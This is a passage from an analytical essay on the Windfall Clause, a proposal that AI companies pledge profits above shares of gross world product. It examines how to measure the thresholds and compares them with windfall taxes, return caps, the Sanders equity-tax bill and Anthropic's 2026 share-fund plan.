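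This works well for disputes over a number, but it does not specify which number the expert should find. The World Bank publishes GWP both at market exchange rates and at PPP. If a contract named the World Bank but not the series, the parties would be left to dispute a difference of about $61 billion in what the firm with a profit of $1.5 trillion owes. The contract would also have to specify which year's total applies, when to read it, and whether later revisions change the amount owed.

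O'Keefe also notes that lawyers generally advise against naming an expert before a dispute arises, because the expert may die, retire or acquire a conflict of interest in the meantime. This advice is relevant to a promise lasting decades. An institution lasts longer than a person, but it can lose its independence or stop publishing a series. In 2021 the World Bank discontinued *Doing Business*, its ranking of countries by their business rules, after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. A safer contract would name a default source and give another body the power to replace it.

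Changes to the definition of GDP are the hardest to provide for. The parties could agree to keep the definition in force when they signed, but statisticians might stop producing figures on that basis. Lenders had a similar problem with Libor, an interest rate that banks used for decades to set payments on loans worth trillions of dollars. When regulators decided to end it, many older contracts had no workable replacement, and the US Congress passed a law in 2022 to supply one.

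The parties to a Windfall Clause could avoid relying on a legislature by agreeing on a rule for adjusting the thresholds when a new standard for measuring GWP replaces the old one. If the new standard raised measured GWP by 2%, for instance, an expert could multiply the percentage thresholds by 100/102 to keep them the same in dollars. The expert would need GWP figures under both standards for at least one year, which statistical agencies often publish when they change their methods.

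## Whether a share of world output picks out the right cases

Even if everyone agreed on the figure for GWP, 1% of it might be the wrong threshold for large payments. The percentage is a round number that O'Keefe and colleagues do not derive from the size of any harm. They hope later versions of the Windfall Function will produce obligations that are "neither too likely nor too unlikely".

### Paying only after wealth has concentrated

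The main published objection to the height of the threshold is in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, where Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that the clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. They compare this with the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked in the 1970s at under 2% of US GDP, or about 0.4% of world output. The US government later broke it up.

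Even with NVIDIA's recent profit margin of about 65%, a firm at the 1% threshold would need sales of 1.5% of GWP, nearly four times Bell's share. With a 20% margin, it would need more than twelve times Bell's share. Huang and Manning expect that governments would split up, regulate or nationalise such a firm before it owed much. If they did not, the firm might be powerful enough to overturn or ignore its promise.

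O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that governments could rely on competition law, because American law does not forbid a monopoly won without anticompetitive conduct. But they accept that a firm with a windfall would be among the most powerful agents in the world and might bribe or threaten officials to avoid paying. A higher threshold increases this risk, since the firm would be more powerful by the time it owed a large sum.

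Huang and Manning understate what the clause would raise. They write that a firm with profits of 10% of GWP would donate about 1.81% of those profits, but the correct figure is 1.81% of GWP, or 18% of the profits. If GWP is $120 trillion, the firm would donate about $2.2 trillion a year instead of $217 billion. The error does not affect their point about timing.

They would prefer to spread ownership and opportunity before the wealth concentrates, an approach known as predistribution. They suggest wider shareholding in AI companies, international pooling of computing power, and AI tools that extend what workers can do instead of replacing them. They also accept that redistribution may be necessary. O'Keefe and colleagues present the clause as a measure for one scenario, to be used alongside policies for others. The two groups disagree mostly about which kind of policy to work on first.

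The high threshold also makes the promise cheap enough for companies to sign. If the 20% rate began at 0.1% of GWP, NVIDIA would owe about $24 billion on its latest four quarters instead of $1.2 billion. A company that expected to owe that much would have good reason to refuse.

Firms may have another reason to sign besides the low cost. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which firms can develop AI faster by taking less care. One firm wins the whole prize. The winner's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. If all the firms promise to donate part of the prize, winning is worth less to them, so they have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. Each firm gives up some of its possible winnings in return for a lower risk of disaster, and often gains on balance.

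In the model's main example, two firms compete, and each considers a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster. The model's formula gives a 23% risk of disaster if neither firm makes a pledge. If both pledge the entire prize, the risk falls to zero. Both are then better off, as long as they consider giving the money away no more than about 40% as bad as a disaster.

The model uses a pledged share of the prize, with no GWP threshold or brackets, and the brackets would take much less than the whole prize. An 18% pledge, the amount a firm with profits of 10% of GWP would owe, lowers the risk in the same example only to about 20%. Firms that consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster would be slightly worse off for signing, but firms that consider it 20% as bad would still gain. The model is better evidence for large pledges than for the illustrative rates. Bova and colleagues also leave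 races with several winners to later research.

### Several large firms instead of one

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about an AI industry dominated by one firm or a few, but under their brackets a single firm would owe far more than several firms with the same combined profits. Suppose ten AI firms each earn 0.9% of GWP. Each owes 0.008% of GWP, so together they owe 0.08%. A single firm that earned 9% of GWP would owe about 1.6%, twenty times as much. If GWP were $120 trillion, profits would total $10.8 trillion in either case, but the ten firms would pay $96 billion and the single firm about $1.9 trillion.

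The difference is partly justified. Ten independent firms have less power than one, because customers can go elsewhere and a government can confront one of them without confronting the whole industry. Competition may also lower their profits. But the same investment funds and wealthy families often own shares in all the large technology companies, so ten firms could concentrate wealth almost as much as one. Having ten suppliers of AI instead of one also doesn't help people who have lost their jobs to it.

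The contract could instead apply the brackets to the combined profits of all signatories and divide the bill in proportion to profit. Each of the ten firms would then owe about 0.16% of GWP, or 18% of its profit. But each firm's bill would depend on the other signatories' profits. A moderately profitable firm might owe a large share of its profit because another signatory had a windfall, and no board could estimate the cost of signing from its own firm's prospects alone. The clause would still not cover the profits of firms that hadn't signed it.

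### A threshold that rises with the economy

Thresholds that rise with GWP can keep very rich firms out of the higher brackets. Suppose AI helps GWP grow tenfold in real terms, from $120 trillion to $1,200 trillion. The 1% threshold rises from $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion. A firm that earns $10 trillion falls below that threshold and owes $88 billion, less than 1% of its profit. If the contract had frozen the thresholds at their 2018 levels, the firm would be in the 50% bracket and would owe about $2.26 trillion. Divided among today's 8.3 billion people, that is about $270 each, compared with $11 under the moving thresholds.

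The case for the moving threshold is that economic power is relative. In a $1,200 trillion economy, $10 trillion buys a smaller share of the world's companies, land and political influence than it would today. Average output per person would be about $145,000 a year at today's population, so governments would have far more income to tax. And if one firm's technology caused all the growth but the firm kept less than 1% of it, most of the gain went to others.

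The case for looking at the absolute sum is that "somebody else" may not include the people who need help. Average output could be very high while people who once lived on wages had almost no income. Governments might not be rich either. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, so GDP could grow while the tax base shrank. A donation of $270 per person would pay for a lot of food and medicine, however much richer the shareholders had become.

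O'Keefe and colleagues' scale-sensitivity requirement favours the moving threshold, but their adequacy requirement may not. The threshold should be relative if the clause is mainly a check on economic power, but there is a strong case for limiting how far it can rise if the clause is mainly a source of relief for people who have lost their livelihoods.

One compromise would start the 20% rate at 1% of GWP or at $3 trillion in today's prices, whichever is lower. The firm in the example would owe about $1.4 trillion under this rule. But $3 trillion would be only 0.25% of GWP by then, not much above NVIDIA's share now. The compromise would raise more money by giving up the idea that a windfall must be extraordinary for its time.

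### Profits with the wrong cause

The formula counts profit from any source, so an oil firm's profits could in principle pass 1% of GWP without any breakthrough in AI. This is very unlikely. Saudi Aramco pumps roughly 10 million barrels of oil a day, so it would need to earn about $270 more on every barrel to add $1 trillion to its yearly profit. An oil company also has little reason to sign the Clause.

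The more likely error is that the clause would apply to an AI firm that earns most of its money from phones or advertising. This does little harm if the concern is concentrated wealth, since a trillion dollars from phones makes shareholders as rich as a trillion from AI. But it might discourage companies with large existing businesses from signing.

A more serious error would be to miss a real breakthrough because competition had passed most of the benefit to customers. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If AI created $50 trillion of value a year and its developers kept 2%, they would share $1 trillion, and none would reach the 1% threshold. Customers would benefit greatly, but the clause would raise almost nothing for people who had lost their jobs.

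In public finance, by contrast, a windfall is profit above a normal return on investment, or above what the firm used to earn. The European Union used the second definition in 2022, when energy prices soared after Russia invaded Ukraine. Under a temporary levy, member states had to charge oil, gas, coal and refining companies at least 33% on any taxable profit more than 20% above the company's own average for 2018 to 2021.

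A rule of this kind would charge NVIDIA far more than the Windfall Clause would. The company's pre-tax profit averaged about $33 billion over the four years to January 2025, then reached $141.5 billion the following year. A 33% charge on profit above 120% of that average would come to about $34 billion. Under the clause, NVIDIA would owe about $215 million for the same year.

Comparing a firm's profits with their past average identifies sudden gains, whatever the firm's size. It identifies entrenched power poorly, because high profits eventually become the firm's normal level. A company that had earned 2% of GWP every year for a decade would owe nothing under a rolling four-year average, but would owe about a tenth of its profit every year under the clause.

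A test based on a normal return would also leave out some very large profits. If a firm had invested $15 trillion in data centres and earned $1.5 trillion a year, its return would be 10%, which investors might consider ordinary. The firm would have no windfall under this test, but it would owe $70.8 billion under the clause if GWP were $120 trillion.

Ramzanali includes a windfall profits tax among the 34 options, along with taxes on AI revenue and on tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Ramzanali also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A measure based on current profit cannot reach such firms, whether it compares that profit with GWP or with past profits.

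### Other measures of a windfall

Market capitalisation can reveal an expected windfall before the profits arrive. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion earlier in 2026, according to *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026). O'Keefe and colleagues call a function based on market capitalisation "especially promising". But under such a function, a firm might owe cash before it had earned any, and a stock-market boom could produce an obligation that looked absurd after a crash.

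Paying in shares avoids the need for cash. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving a nonprofit bonds that convert into shares only if the firm reaches a windfall. The nonprofit would then receive part of all later profits, at the expense of the other shareholders. The contract would still need a trigger, which could be profits reaching a set percentage of GWP.

A cap on investors' returns measures how much the owners have gained, without comparing it to the world economy. Under the cap OpenAI adopted in 2019, its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Such a cap directly limits how rich early backers become, but it is less effective once a company has raised a lot of money. If investors put in $100 billion under a cap of 20 times their investment, they could collect $2 trillion before the public received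 anything.

OpenAI abandoned the cap on returns when it reorganised in October 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the cap made sense when one dominant AI developer seemed likely, but not in a world with many strong ones. The nonprofit kept control of the company and received about 26% of its shares, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

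The table compares how the measures would treat three kinds of firm.

| Measure | AI developer with a high valuation but no profit | Ten AI firms that each earn 0.9% of GWP | One firm that earns 2% of GWP every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of GWP | Owes nothing | Owe less than 1% of profit | Owes about a tenth of profit |
| Profit above a fixed $1 trillion | Owes nothing | All owe something at today's GWP | Owes a share of the excess |
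| Market capitalisation | May owe before it can pay | Probably all owe | Owes |
| Profit above the firm's past average | Owes nothing | Owe while profits rise quickly | Owes nothing once the average catches up |
| Cap on investors' returns | Owes nothing yet | Depends on the sums invested | Depends on the sums invested |
| Immediate transfer of shares | Hands over shares now | Hand over shares now | Hands over shares now |

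### Proposals from 2026

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take shares in AI companies immediately, through a one-time 50% tax payable in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the stock, pay dividends to Americans and spend money on needs such as housing and health care. Sanders said the tax would fall on something "far more valuable" than profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*.

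Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* defines a large AI company as any corporation or partnership whose AI businesses take in more than $200 million a year. A summary of the bill counts AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics as AI businesses. The Windfall Clause's threshold of 1% of gross world product is currently about 6,000 times as high, and it applies to profit, not sales. The bill would therefore include many companies that have never had a windfall and may never have one.

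The bill would address the problem of cause by making companies separate their AI businesses from the rest, so that the tax fell only on AI. This would invite the disputes that O'Keefe and colleagues avoid by counting all profit. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* says that the government's stake would stay at 50% when a company issued new shares, so the new shares would dilute only the other shareholders. That could make it harder to raise money. Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

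The companies' own plans do not use GWP either. Pollard and Grantham-Philips describe several under discussion in October 2026. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund with stakes in AI-driven growth, and its nonprofit had committed $1 billion to grants. Elon Musk had pledged to donate some of his SpaceX shares.

Anthropic's plan, set out in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), is the most specific. The company commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. A tenfold rise in value would allow another 10% of the shares if each step is 50% above the last, or another 36% if each step is half of the original baseline.

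This trigger depends only on Anthropic's value. If the company grew in line with a booming world economy, the fund could still receive more shares, whereas under the Windfall Clause a firm's profits as a share of world output would not change. The plan starts without waiting for a windfall, but Anthropic gives up less control than a signatory would, because it will wholly own the fund and its board will decide whether to add the extra shares.
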